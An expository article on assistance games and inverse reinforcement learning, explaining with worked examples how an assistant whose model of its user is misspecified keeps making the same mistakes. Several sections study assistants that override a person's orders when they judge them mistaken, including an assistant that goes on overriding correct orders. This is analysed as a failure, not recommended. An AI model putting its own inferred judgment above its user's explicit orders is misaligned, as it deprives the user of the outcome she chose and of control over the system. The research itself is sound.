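# Persistent Error in AI Assistants with a Wrong Model of the Person They Serve

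## Assistants that learn what a person wants, and the model of the person they rely on

An AI assistant can try to infer what its user wants from what the user does. To do this it needs a model of the user, because behaviour is evidence about goals only if one assumes some link between the two. A persistent error is a loss that the assistant keeps causing, decision after decision, because its model of the user is wrong in a way that more observation does not correct. Much of the theory on this subject grew out of assistance games, a mathematical framework in which a person knows the goal and a machine has to learn it while helping.

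### Why leave the objective open

Designers usually build a goal-directed system by writing a reward function, which gives every outcome a number, and letting an optimiser find the behaviour with the highest total. This goes wrong when the function differs from what the designer meant. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, indefinitely. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), adds the commercial example of recommendation systems that maximise engagement and end up promoting polarising or addictive content. The optimiser in these systems does its job well, and a better one would do it more thoroughly, so he expects wrong objectives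 to do more harm as systems improve.

The alternative is to fix the machine's objective as "get this person as much reward as possible" and leave it uncertain what the person's reward is. The machine then has a reason to watch and to ask. (It may also have a reason to let the person switch it off, though that depends on its model of the person too.)

Because people give bad orders, a machine that simply does as it is told may not serve them best. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a simple repeated setting in which a robot infers a person's preferences from her orders and acts on the inference. They proved that if the robot's model of the person is correct, it does at least as well on average as a robot that obeys every order, and better if she sometimes errs. The result depends heavily on the model being correct.

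### The assistance game

The idea of inferring goals from behaviour is older than the game. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng developed around 2000, tries to infer the reward function a person was maximising from a record of what she did. It is related to the economic concept of revealed preference. One tempting way to use it is to watch people, infer their reward function, and have the machine maximise it.

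Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in inverse reinforcement learning. First, a robot that watches a person make coffee every morning could learn to want coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot maximize her reward instead of copying her desires. The second, deeper flaw is that the method assumes the person acts efficiently, as if alone, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot how to make it. A person who knew the robot was learning might show it where the spare supplies are, or let it try and spoil a cup.

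Their answer was to put both parties into one game. The human is H and the assistant is R, and the game has these parts:

- a set of world states, and a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current one and both players' actions;
- a set of actions for H and another for R;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters θ, where θ stands for whatever fixes what H values;
- a reward function r(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which pays both players the same amount;
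- a prior, meaning a probability distribution over the starting state and θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

The game starts with a state and a θ drawn at random from the prior. Only H sees θ. At every step, both players see the current state, choose their actions, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. In this account R does not observe the reward, so it can learn about θ only from H. The shared reward gives H a reason to teach and R a reason to learn, so neither has to be instructed to. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) explains that the game was originally called "cooperative" because R must infer θ from H's actions and H gains by acting informatively.

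R has no wants of its own, unlike an employee, whose wants an employer must redirect with incentives. Any misalignment between the two players therefore comes from what R does not know. In 2014, Alan Fern and colleagues published a close forerunner, the "hidden-goal MDP", which treated the person as part of the environment. The 2016 version made her a player. Later work has loosened other assumptions. For instance, *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that both players see the whole state.

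The 2016 paper proves that there is always a best pair of strategies in which R's behaviour depends only on the current state and its belief about θ. R can therefore store everything it has learned about H in a single probability distribution over Θ. If the truth about H lies outside Θ, that distribution cannot represent it.

### One update, worked by hand

To learn from an action, R needs to know how probable that action would be under each θ. This is the behavioural model, P(action | θ). Bayes' rule does the rest:

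P(θ | action) ∝ P(action | θ) × P(θ)

The most common choice of behavioural model is the noisily rational human, also called Boltzmann-rational, who picks better actions more often but not always:

P(a) ∝ exp(βQ(a; θ))

Q(a; θ) is the value of action a to someone with parameter θ, counting what follows from it. The number β sets how reliable she is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches perfection. (Some authors, Milli and colleagues among them, divide by β instead, so that their large β means more noise.)

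Suppose a person, H, books flights and an assistant, R, arranges the rest of her travel. R describes every option by two features, speed and cheapness, where a feature is a measurable property that may matter to H. Her reward is a weighted sum of the two, and θ is the pair of weights. R thinks H is equally likely to be hurried, with weights of 0.75 on speed and 0.25 on cheapness, or thrifty, with weights of 0.25 on speed and 0.75 on cheapness.

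H now chooses between a direct flight, which scores 2 for speed and 0 for cheapness, and a flight with a layover, which scores 0 for speed and 2 for cheapness. The direct flight is worth 1.5 to the hurried person and 0.5 to the thrifty one, while the layover is worth 0.5 to the hurried person and 1.5 to the thrifty one. With β = 1, the hurried person books the direct flight with probability e^1.5 / (e^1.5 + e^0.5), or about 0.73, and the thrifty person books it with probability of about 0.27.

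She books direct. R's belief in "hurried" rises from the even prior of 0.50 to 0.73. If R had assumed β = 3, it would have risen to 0.95, and with β = 0 it would not have changed.

The new belief changes what R does. In a one-off decision with a reward of this kind, R does best to act on the average θ under its belief. The average weight on speed has risen from 0.50 to about 0.62. Suppose R must get her to the airport by taxi (speed 3, cheapness 0) or by bus (speed 0, cheapness 4). Before the booking, the bus had the higher expected reward, 2.0 against 1.5 for the taxi. Now the taxi has the higher expected reward, about 1.85 against 1.54 for the bus.

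Without noise, the model would treat the person as perfectly rational, as early inverse reinforcement learning did. One direct booking would then rule out "thrifty" for good, and a layover the week after would rule out "hurried" as well, leaving R with no hypothesis. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, by a researcher who worked on assistance games as a student in 2017, gives two reasons why the field could not keep assuming perfect rationality: people are not fully rational, and the set of reward functions under consideration almost certainly leaves out the person's true preferences. Noise lets R carry on in both cases, though not necessarily towards the right answer.

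### Learning first, or learning while helping

One of the two ways to use such inferences is to learn a reward function, stop learning, and then optimise that function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat this as a special kind of assistance game and give a small example. The person, H, makes two items of office supplies, and then the assistant, R, makes a large batch on its own, either 90 of one item or 50 of each. H gives paperclips a weight of θ, between 0 and 1, and staples a weight of 1 − θ. R starts out treating every value of θ as equally likely, and assumes that H makes two staples if θ is below one third. H does make two staples, so R's belief is now spread evenly between 0 and one third, with a mean of one sixth. At that mean, 90 staples are worth 75 and the mixed batch is worth 50, so R makes the staples. H has no further turn, so she cannot show R if it has misread her.

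Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the dominant way of training chatbots, also follows this order. Developers first fit a reward model to people's judgements of an AI's answers, then train the AI to score well on it. RLHF had become the default by 2022, according to the *Post-mortem*, while assistance games were never widely adopted because they were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings.

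In assistance proper, R acts while it is still learning, and H can react. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistant of this kind for the video game Minecraft. It helps a player build a house whose design only the player can see. There are more than 10^400 possible goals, whereas earlier studies had used fewer than 20. When the assistant built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks. A simulated player working alone completed about 71% of the house with 200 building actions. With the assistant, the pair completed about 80%, and the player needed only 158 building actions. The assistant also reduced the number of actions that real players needed, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

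That is good evidence that these games can scale up, but R still depends on its model of the person. Laidlaw and colleagues had to supply a model that predicts how a human acts and responds, and they consider an accurate one essential. They also studied which kind of human model produces the most helpful assistant.

An assistant can rely less on such a model if it observes the reward itself. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game in which H's preference may change from round to round. R sees only H's action before it must respond, and afterwards learns what reward the two of them earned. The paper gives the first efficient learning algorithms with a proven guarantee for repeated assistance games. Over many rounds, the pair earns on average at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies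 would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. But H has to run her half of the algorithm, and R needs the true reward after every round, which people do not usually give an assistant when they book flights, for example.

### Two places where the model can be wrong

R's model of the person, called the human model, consists of a hypothesis space Θ, which specifies what H could want, and a behavioural model, which describes how her wants affect what she does. The human model is misspecified if no setting of it matches the real person.

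In the direct flight example, suppose H books the flight because she is afraid of take-offs and a layover would mean two of them. R has features for speed and cheapness but none for take-offs, so nothing in Θ describes her actual preferences. The closest match in Θ is a person in a hurry, so R orders her a taxi, even though she is in no hurry and would rather save the money.

Or suppose that H is thrifty, as in R's second hypothesis, but the booking site lists direct flights at the top and she clicks on the first result out of habit. Her bookings look the same as in the previous case, but now the truth is in Θ. The error is in the behavioural model, which includes the assumption that she compared both flights, so R mistakes a habit for a preference.

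In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) define misspecification for the behavioural part of the model. A true rule, g, turns a person's reward function into behaviour, and the learner assumes a rule, f. The model is misspecified if f and g differ. With unlimited data, the learner settles on a reward function that would produce, under f, the behaviour that g actually produced. A misspecified model may do no harm, since the inferred reward may still rank actions correctly. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats as central the question of whether a mostly accurate behavioural model is good enough, or whether a slight error in it can make the inferred reward very wrong.

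Skalse and Abate do not expect the model of the person to be right, except perhaps in narrow domains. The three standard behavioural models are perfect rationality, Boltzmann rationality, and a relative of Boltzmann rationality called maximal causal entropy. All three are very simple, and researchers have already found differences between human data and data generated from such assumptions.

Even a huge hypothesis space may not contain the truth. The Minecraft assistant has 10^400 possible goals to choose from, but every one is an arrangement of blocks, and none would match a player who cared about laying the roof herself. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) objects more broadly that assistance games replace the problem of specifying a reward function with the problem of specifying a prior over reward functions. This seems half right. Including the true reward function somewhere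 in a prior is a good deal easier than naming it, but the prior still has to include it.

If the true person is not among those R can represent, R can repeat the same mistake indefinitely. In the flight example, every direct booking multiplies R's odds on "hurried" by e, about 2.7. After ten in a row the odds are about 22,000 to 1, and if R learns only from bookings, it keeps ordering taxis. For the thrifty H who clicks on the top result, a taxi is worth 0.75 and the bus would have been worth 3, so she loses 2.25 on the hundredth taxi just as she did on the first. Hadfield-Menell claims more generally that if a robot's preference model leaves out something the person cares about, the probability that the robot picks a worse action than it could have chosen never falls to zero.

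## Error that shrinks with data and error that does not

An assistant that starts out knowing nothing about its user will make mistakes, so a few unwanted taxis in the first week are little evidence that its model of her is wrong. The important question is whether the mistakes disappear as it watches her. Statisticians have had most of the answer since the 1960s for the simplest case, in which the assistant's own actions don't affect what it observes.

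### When more data is enough

Estimation error is the error R makes because it has seen too little of H's behaviour. It vanishes if three things are true:

- Θ contains the true θ, and R's prior puts some probability on the region around it.
- H really acts in the way that the behavioural model P(action | θ) describes.
- θ is identifiable, meaning that no other parameter in Θ predicts the same behaviour.

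These are the conditions, in the terms of an assistance game, of the classical Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) restate in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*. The theorem also requires the model's predictions to vary smoothly with θ. Under these conditions, R's belief approaches a bell curve centred close to the true θ, whose width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations, so halving the width takes four times as much data.

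Milli and colleagues analyzed how this affects H in their order-following game. They measured success by the autonomy advantage, the expected extra reward from R acting on its own estimate instead of following H's order. They proved that if R's estimate converges on θ, the advantage rises to its maximum, which is the gap in expected reward between the best orders H could give and the ones she does give. R ends up obeying her when her order is the best one available and overriding her otherwise. As written, the proof needs the estimate to equal θ exactly with probability approaching one, which an estimate on a continuous scale will not do. Getting close is enough in this game, though, because a small error in the weights reduces the reward only slightly. A careless H has more to gain from such an R than a careful H does, but her orders are noisier evidence, so the gain takes longer to arrive.

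Regret puts this in terms of totals. It is the reward lost over T rounds compared with always taking the best action:

Regret(T) = Σ [r(best action in round t) − r(R's action in round t)], summed over t = 1, …, T

Regret is sublinear if the average loss per round, Regret(T)/T, tends to zero, and linear if that average stays above some positive number. When the three conditions hold and the reward is a weighted sum of features, regret typically grows only as fast as the logarithm of T. If R's estimate of the weights points in slightly the wrong direction, the loss per round is proportional to the square of the angle between the estimated and true weights. That angle shrinks like 1/√n, so the loss in round n shrinks like 1/n, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T grows like log T.

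Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' 63% guarantee for repeated assistance games is also a sublinear bound, but for a much harder problem. The pair's total shortfall from that 63% grows no faster than T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors, so the bound on the gap per round shrinks like T^(−1/4), and halving it takes sixteen times as many rounds. If H and R agree beforehand on a code that H can use to signal, through her actions, which strategy R should switch to, the bound on the total improves to √T, and halving the per-round bound takes only four times as many rounds. R needs no hypothesis about H's psychology, because it sees the reward and H plays her half of the algorithm as written. An assistant that never sees the reward has to rely on a model of H.

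### What a wrong model settles on

Suppose now that none of R's hypotheses is true. Bayes' rule still updates R's beliefs after every observation. In *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, Berk (1966) worked out how those beliefs behave as observations accumulate.

The answer uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly a hypothesis predicts data that really come from somewhere else. If P is the true distribution of H's behaviour y, and Pθ is the distribution that θ predicts, then

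D(P‖Pθ) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Pθ(y)], summed over all y

The divergence is zero if the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Under Berk's conditions, R's belief ends up concentrated on the parameters with the smallest divergence:

θ* = the θ in Θ that minimises D(P‖Pθ)

θ* is the best-fit parameter. If the model is right, θ* is the truth. If it is wrong, θ* is whichever member of Θ makes H's behaviour least surprising, and R approaches certainty about it in just the same way.

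Economists use this theorem a good deal to study people who learn with wrong models. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) calls it central to that literature, and states it for "exogenous" learning, where the learner's actions do not affect the evidence. (Where they do, the best-fit parameter can depend on the learner's own policy, as Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) set out in *Epistemic Traps*.)

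One can see why the theorem holds by looking at the odds between two parameters, θ and θ′. After n observations,

log odds = log prior odds + Σ log [Pθ(y) / Pθ′(y)], summed over the n observations

By the law of large numbers, the average term in the sum approaches D(P‖Pθ′) − D(P‖Pθ). So if θ fits better than θ′ by an amount d, the odds of θ over θ′ grow roughly like e^(nd), and any fixed prior odds soon stop mattering.

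The woman who is afraid of take-offs books a direct flight every time. The probability of each direct booking is 0.73 under the "hurried" hypothesis and 0.27 under the "thrifty" one, so their divergences from her real behaviour are 0.31 and 1.31. The difference is exactly 1, which is why each booking multiplied the odds on "hurried" by e. Thirty direct bookings in a row would be unlikely under either hypothesis, with a probability of only about 1 in 12,000 even under "hurried". R's confidence in "hurried" still rises, because Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses only with each other.

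There may also be more than one best-fit parameter. Berk showed that the belief then concentrates on the set of best-fit parameters but need not converge on any one of them. Suppose a different H takes whichever flight has an aisle seat left, which is the direct one half the time. "Hurried" and "thrifty" fit her equally badly. Each booking moves R's log odds up or down by 1 with equal chance, so the log odds follow a random walk. After 10,000 bookings they are typically around 100 in one direction or the other. R is then almost certain that she is hurried or almost certain that she is thrifty, and given long enough it will become just as certain of the opposite.

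Berk's later paper, *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970), gave conditions under which the belief converges to a single point even if the model is wrong. When several candidates fit almost equally well, the belief can still fail to settle over any realistic stretch of time. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) simulated a principal who had to learn an agent's model of the world from a list of candidates that left out the true one. The closest candidate, with a divergence of only 0.002, kept some probability throughout, but so did several others, and the principal's belief never converged. The simulations used a softened update rule instead of plain Bayes, so they are weak evidence about an exact Bayesian learner. But an exact learner would also be slow, because if two divergences differ by 0.001, it takes about a thousand observations to multiply the odds by e.

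The same thing happens outside Bayesian statistics. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, Halbert White (1982) showed that the maximum likelihood estimate, the parameter that makes the data most probable, also converges to a well-defined limit when the model is wrong. That limit may or may not be right about the quantities one cares about. Reviewing White's later monograph, the statistician Cosma Shalizi explains that "consistency" for such models has to mean something more modest, convergence to the best approximation to the truth. Making the model more flexible does not, in principle, remove the problem. In *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) extended the Bayesian result to models with infinitely many parameters and again found that belief gathers near the points of least divergence that the prior allows.

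Their 2012 paper adds that R's stated uncertainty becomes unreliable too. Suppose R assumes that its measurements have a standard deviation of 1 when the true figure is 2. Its 95% intervals for the best-fit parameter θ* will then contain θ* only about 67% of the time. Other mismatches can make the intervals far too wide. So R's error bars are not a reliable guide to how well it has located θ*, let alone to how far θ* is from the truth.

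### A hidden feature, worked in full

Even so, H might lose nothing, because θ* could still lead to good actions. In the following small example, it leads to bad ones.

In every round, H chooses between two actions, which differ by D1 on one feature and by D2 on another. D1 and D2 are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, with new draws each round. H cares about the two features equally, so the first action is better for her when D1 + D2 is positive and the second when it is negative. She always orders the better action. R sees D1 and hears the order, but it has no feature for D2. R assumes that H is noisily rational and gives D1 some unknown weight. It then either carries out the order or takes the other action.

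R soon learns which direction D1 counts in, because three in four orders agree with the sign of D1. After twenty orders, the chance that R has the direction wrong is only about 1 in 1,000. From then on, R always takes whichever action D1 favours. Further orders sharpen its estimate of how much weight H gives D1, but the size of that weight does not affect which action ranks highest.

D1 and D1 + D2 have a correlation of 1/√2, the cosine of 45 degrees. Two normal variables with that correlation have opposite signs in 45/180 of cases, so R overrides 25% of H's orders. Every override is wrong because H never errs.

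To put a price on this, count reward relative to tossing a coin between the two actions. The better action then earns |D1 + D2|/2, and following the sign of D1 earns |D1|/2 on average, because D2 is as likely to help as to hurt. The averages are:

- obeying H: 1/√π ≈ 0.564 a round
- following the sign of D1: 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399 a round

R loses about 0.165 a round, or 165 over 1,000 rounds and 1,650 over 10,000. This is linear regret, meaning that the total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. It does so because R's mistakes harm H as much, on average, in round 10,000 as in round 100, and nothing R can learn from H's orders reduces them.

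By comparison, an R that can see both features but has not yet learned the weights properly might have an estimate that points 10 degrees away from the true direction. It earns cos 10° ≈ 98.5% of the maximum and loses only 0.009 a round. (Ignoring D2 amounts to pointing 45 degrees away.) That loss also shrinks with data. If R is 10 degrees off after 100 rounds and improves at the usual rate, it loses about 2 in total between rounds 100 and 1,000, and about another 2 between rounds 1,000 and 10,000. Over that second period, the R without the hidden feature loses nearly 1,500.

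R has no way to notice anything odd about H's orders. Given D1, H orders the first action whenever D2 is greater than −D1, which happens with probability Φ(D1), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose another person cares only about D1 but misjudges every comparison by a random error, normally distributed with variance 1. She orders the first action whenever D1 plus her error is positive, which also happens with probability Φ(D1). For any value of D1, the two people are equally likely to give each order, so R cannot tell them apart however many orders it sees.

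Yet R should obey the first person and override the second. The second person does err in 25% of her orders. She earns 0.282 a round if R obeys and 0.399 if R follows the sign of D1, so overriding gains her 0.117 a round. The same policy lowers the first person's earnings by 0.165 a round. R's model includes only the second kind of person, so R mistakenly counts a gain in every round in which it harms the first.

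R fits H's orders about as well as possible. If its behavioural model assumes normally distributed noise, it reproduces them exactly. With the Boltzmann model (and β = 1), the best-fit weight on D1 is about 1.70, and the predicted probabilities are within one percentage point of the real ones at every value of D1. Xu and colleagues call a model misspecified if, for some action, the smallest divergence it can achieve is above zero. The normal-noise version of R would not count as misspecified under this definition, yet it would still wrongly override a quarter of H's orders. Its human model is misspecified even though its predictions of her orders happen to be right, because H cares about something that no θ in Θ represents.

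Econometricians have long known that the influence of a missing variable can be absorbed into the noise term, and they tend to find this reassuring. *Robustness of Logit Analysis* (Cramer, 2006) studied models of yes-or-no choices that leave out a relevant variable unrelated to the others. If that variable and the original noise are both normal, the smaller model holds exactly, with the remaining weights scaled down. For logistic noise, which gives the same formula as Boltzmann choice between two options, Cramer simulated 3,000 choices governed by two equally important variables, then dropped one variable from the model. Across 100 repetitions, the estimated weight on the other fell from 1.00 to 0.66, while its average effect on the choices stayed the same. The average effect also stayed the same when the dropped variable had a skewed distribution or took only two values.

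Cramer concluded that logistic regression is robust, which is reasonable if the aim is to estimate how people respond on average. But an assistant has to choose the right action in each case, and an accurate average is little help with that. In one of Cramer's samples, dropping the variable lowered the log-likelihood, a standard measure of fit, from about −1,199 to −1,748. This is a very large drop, but only someone who has recorded the missing variable can make the comparison.

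### When overriding still pays

H was perfect in the example, which stacks it in favour of obedience. Suppose instead that she gives weight a to the feature R can see and weight b to the hidden one, and that her orders contain normal noise of variance s². She orders the first action if aD1 + bD2 plus the noise is positive. With a above zero, the expected rewards per round are:

- obeying H: (1/√(2π)) × (a² + b²) / √(a² + b² + s²)
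- following the sign of D1: (1/√(2π)) × a

Setting the second above the first, squaring and rearranging gives the condition for overriding to beat obedience:

s² > b²(a² + b²) / a²

With equal weights of 1, the noise variance has to exceed 2. At a variance of 2, H is wrong in 25% of her orders. For any weights, H errs at the break-even point exactly as often as R does by ignoring the hidden feature. The table sets a to 1 and varies b.

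| Hidden weight b | Share of orders R overrides if H never errs | Share of the best possible reward R earns | Noise variance s² above which overriding beats obeying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.2% | 99.5% | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 14.8% | 89.4% | 0.31 |
| 1 | 25% | 70.7% | 2 |
| 2 | 35.2% | 44.7% | 20 |

So a missing feature doesn't always make obedience the better policy. If the feature is minor, even a slightly careless H is better off with an R that overrides her. If it matters twice as much as everything R can see, H has to choose very badly before an R that overrides her is an improvement. Milli and colleagues likewise found, in simulations with ten features, that an R with features missing can do worse than one that simply obeys.

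R cannot tell from the orders which row it is in. Given D1, the probability that H orders the first action is Φ(aD1/√(b² + s²)). From the orders, R can estimate how large b² + s² is relative to a², but not how much of that sum is due to her carelessness and how much to her caring about something else. The case for overriding her depends entirely on that split. If the designer leaves the hidden feature out of Θ, R in effect assumes that the whole sum is due to carelessness.

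R can do better than obedience and still have a persistent error. With equal weights and a noise variance of 3, R earns about 0.357 a round by obeying and 0.399 by following D1, so it has a positive autonomy advantage. The best action would have earned 0.564, so R's regret still grows linearly. H's own regret would also grow linearly if R obeyed.

### Losses with other causes

Several other problems can produce mistakes that look much like this one. Distinguishing them matters because they have different remedies.

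Non-identifiability is the problem most similar to misspecification. Suppose H only ever chooses between two flights, one of which is one point better on both speed and cheapness. The hurried person and the thrifty person value that difference equally, so they are equally likely to choose the better flight, and R's belief stays at 50–50 however many bookings it sees. R may well keep making mistakes about ground transport. But the truth is still among the hypotheses R considers possible, and its belief accurately reflects its uncertainty. A different kind of evidence would resolve that uncertainty, such as the answer to a single question or a few choices between a fast flight and a cheap one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* separates this problem from misspecification, and cites a 2021 result by Cao and colleagues that combining evidence from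 several environments can reduce the ambiguity.

The hidden-feature example is a borderline case between the two. If R's model had included both a person who cares about something unseen and one who is merely careless, their identical orders would have made them impossible to tell apart, which is non-identifiability. R would have remained unsure and had a reason to ask. Because the model left out the person who cares about something unseen, R became certain that the person was careless.

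A poor prior is a much milder problem, provided it gives the truth some probability. Suppose H is hurried and books as the Boltzmann model with β = 1 predicts, but R starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against H being hurried. Each booking adds 0.46 on average to the log odds that H is hurried, so about fifteen bookings bring the odds to even. A prior that gives the truth zero probability has the same effect as leaving the truth out of Θ, and no amount of evidence can correct it.

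If H's preferences change, an R that has learned last year's preferences perfectly will be wrong this year. It recovers if its model allows for change, for instance by giving less weight to old observations. An R whose model treats θ as fixed is misspecified, and if H switches back and forth, it can end up with a blend of her preferences that never suits her. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give algorithms that tolerate changing preferences, but only if the whole sequence is fixed before play begins. They prove that learning has fundamental limits if H's next preference can depend on what the pair has done so far.

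Finally, R may know exactly what H wants and still fail to find the action that achieves it. More observations of H will not help with this, but more computing power or a better planning algorithm may. For example, if the 63% ceiling on efficient algorithms for repeated assistance games holds, a pair of efficient learners can lose a fixed share of the reward indefinitely in the hardest games, even though R has no wrong beliefs about H. A persistent loss therefore does not prove that the human model is wrong. To find the cause, one has to check whether the loss goes away with more of the same data, a different kind of data, more computation, or only a change to Θ or to the behavioural model.

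### When a wrong model does no harm

Every practical model of a human is wrong in some respect, but some errors are harmless. An error is harmless if the best-fit parameter leads R to the same actions as the truth would in the decisions R will face.

A wrong guess about how reliable H is can pass this test. Under the Boltzmann model, H's behaviour depends only on the product βθ when θ is a list of weights. If R assumes a β twice as large as the real one, its maximum likelihood estimate of θ is half as large but points in the same direction, so R ranks every pair of actions as it would with the right β. Milli and colleagues proved this for their order-following game. They also showed that the result fails for an R that averages over its whole belief, because β then determines how much each order counts relative to the prior. In the flight example, one booking took R from 0.50 to either 0.73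 or 0.95, depending on the assumed β. If R's prior covers weights of every size and direction, though, that discrepancy should fade as orders accumulate, leaving only an error in scale.

In a parallel result from statistics, *Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Methods* (Monfort, Trognon and Gourieroux, 1984) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a likelihood of the wrong form to recover the true parameters of a mean. The measurements with the misjudged standard deviation are a simple instance, because R's estimate still converges on the true mean even though its error bars are wrong. If R's actions depend only on that estimate, H loses nothing in the long run.

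A persistent error can also be too small to worry about. In the first row of the table, R ignores a feature with a tenth of the weight of the one it sees, and H loses half a percent of the reward she could have had. She loses 1.5% with an R that sees both features but is 10 degrees off, so she is better off with the cruder model at first. The richer model becomes better only once learning brings its error below about 6 degrees.

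Whether an error is harmless depends on the decision as well as the model. The R that has mistaken a fear of take-offs for hurry will book direct flights for her, which is what she wants, and it can do so for years without a complaint. The same belief makes it order the wrong transport to the airport. R picks the right flight even though it predicts her bookings poorly, expecting a layover about a quarter of the time when she never chooses one. In the hidden-feature example, R predicts H's orders almost perfectly but picks the wrong action in a quarter of the rounds. How well the model fits her behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how well the assistant serves her, and someone checking an assistant needs to know which decisions it will make with its beliefs.

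## When the assistant cannot represent something the person cares about

The hidden-feature example had two features and a person who never made a mistake. Milli and colleagues studied the same fault with ten features, ten possible actions, and a person who often made mistakes.

### The order-following game

In each round of their game, H and R face a new set of actions. Each action a has a list of features φ(a), and its reward is the weighted sum θ·φ(a). H knows θ and orders one of the actions. R sees the order and the features, then either obeys or does something else. R's choice in one round doesn't affect the next, so R never has to give up reward now to learn more later.

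R's obedience is the probability that it does what H ordered. A fully obedient R has an autonomy advantage of zero by definition, so R can only improve on H's orders by sometimes disobeying them. If R has the right model of H and acts on the mean of its belief about θ, its expected advantage is never negative in any round, because R can always obey when that looks best. As the advantage rises to its maximum, obedience falls to the probability that H's order is the best available.

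Milli and colleagues also proved that blind obedience is the best policy if and only if H is perfectly rational. Suppose that H never errs and R knows it. After each order, R can discard every θ under which that order was not the best. All the remaining values of θ rank the latest order first, so R should obey whichever of them is true. If H does sometimes err, an R that learns θ will eventually recognise some of her errors, and then it can do better by correcting them. (This half of the proof needs her orders to be informative. If she ordered at random, R would learn nothing from them and might as well obey.)

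These theorems all assume that R has the right model. Under that assumption, they seem to favour an assistant that overrides people, since nobody is perfectly rational. Milli and colleagues think a real R would almost certainly have the wrong model, and they warn that "the autonomy advantage can easily become the rebellion regret".

### Ten features, some of them missing

To see what a wrong model does, they simulated the game with a noisily rational H. They drew her ten weights and the features of every action from standard normal distributions, and R used the maximum likelihood estimate of θ. They varied the number of features R could see. With fewer than ten, R was missing features H cared about, and with more than ten, it had extra features that she gave no weight to.

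In Hadfield-Menell's dissertation, extra features made no difference at the start, while an R with missing features disobeyed too often and lost reward. After 10 orders, both kinds of R were doing worse than one with exactly the right features. The R with extra features was too obedient and let through mistakes it could have caught, while the R with missing features was still too disobedient. After 100 orders, extra features no longer caused a loss, but the R with missing features had not recovered and was still overriding correct orders.

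R disobeys at the very start, even though it has no evidence against H, because it can only choose an action that is best under some θ in Θ. Suppose R describes hotels only by their number of stars, and H orders the three-star hotel from a list that runs from one star to five because it is next door to her meeting. A positive weight on stars makes the five-star hotel best, and a negative weight makes the one-star hotel best. No weight makes the three-star hotel the single best choice, so R overrides her however often she repeats the order.

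If R can see only one feature of ten actions, only the actions with the highest and lowest values of that feature can be best, so R rejects the other eight whatever H says. If R can see nine or more features, each of ten randomly drawn actions is best under some set of weights. Milli and colleagues proved that a maximum likelihood R then follows H's first order, provided the size of the weights is suitably limited, and they used this result to build a test for missing features.

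One can also work out where R ends up after a very large number of orders. In this set-up it learns the right proportions between the weights it can see, and picks whichever action scores best on those. If R sees j of the ten features, it earns roughly √(j/10) of the best possible reward. Averaging over H's random weights gives these figures:

| Features R can see | Share of the best possible reward R eventually earns |
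|---|---|
| 9 | 95% |
| 7 | 83% |
| 5 | 69% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 1 | 26% |

H makes many mistakes, so following her orders earns about 70% of the best possible reward. An R that sees six features therefore eventually does better than one that simply obeys her, an R that sees five does about as well, and an R that sees fewer does worse. But R's regret grows linearly in every row of the table.

The 70% depends on how noisy H is, and two accounts of the same experiment report β = 2 but define β differently. Milli and colleagues write the behavioural model as exp(Q/β), while Hadfield-Menell's dissertation uses exp(βQ), the form used here. In this form, the 2017 setting from Milli and colleagues is β = 0.5. If one of two actions is better by a point, H picks it 62% of the time with β = 0.5 and 88% of the time with β = 2. With β = 2, her orders in the ten-feature game would earn about 98% of the best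 possible reward, and a single missing feature would be enough to make R worse than an obedient robot.

The simulated H almost certainly had β = 0.5, not 2. The scale on the dissertation's chart of the autonomy advantage runs up to 1.6, and the largest possible advantage is about 1.4 a round with β = 0.5 but only about 0.1 with β = 2. The dissertation probably kept the old value of β when it changed the formula.

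### Why extra features cost so much less

If the assistant's model includes features that the person ignores, the true parameter θ, which has zeros for those features, is still in Θ, the set of parameters the assistant considers. The assistant has to learn those zeros from data, so it needs more orders to reach a given accuracy, roughly twice as many if it has twice as many features. This estimation error shrinks as the person gives more orders. But if the model lacks a feature the person cares about, no parameter in Θ matches the person, and further orders only make the assistant more confident in the one that fits best.

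Hadfield-Menell calls the result "persistent misalignment". He uses the simulation, rather than a theorem about missing features, to support his claim that the mistakes never stop, but there is also a short argument for it. Once R's estimate has settled, R ranks actions by their visible features alone. If the hidden features sometimes differ by enough to reverse that ranking, R picks the worse action each time this happens, and it keeps happening. The claim needs this condition, because if the breakfast at every hotel were exactly as good as its star rating, R could choose equally well using star ratings alone.

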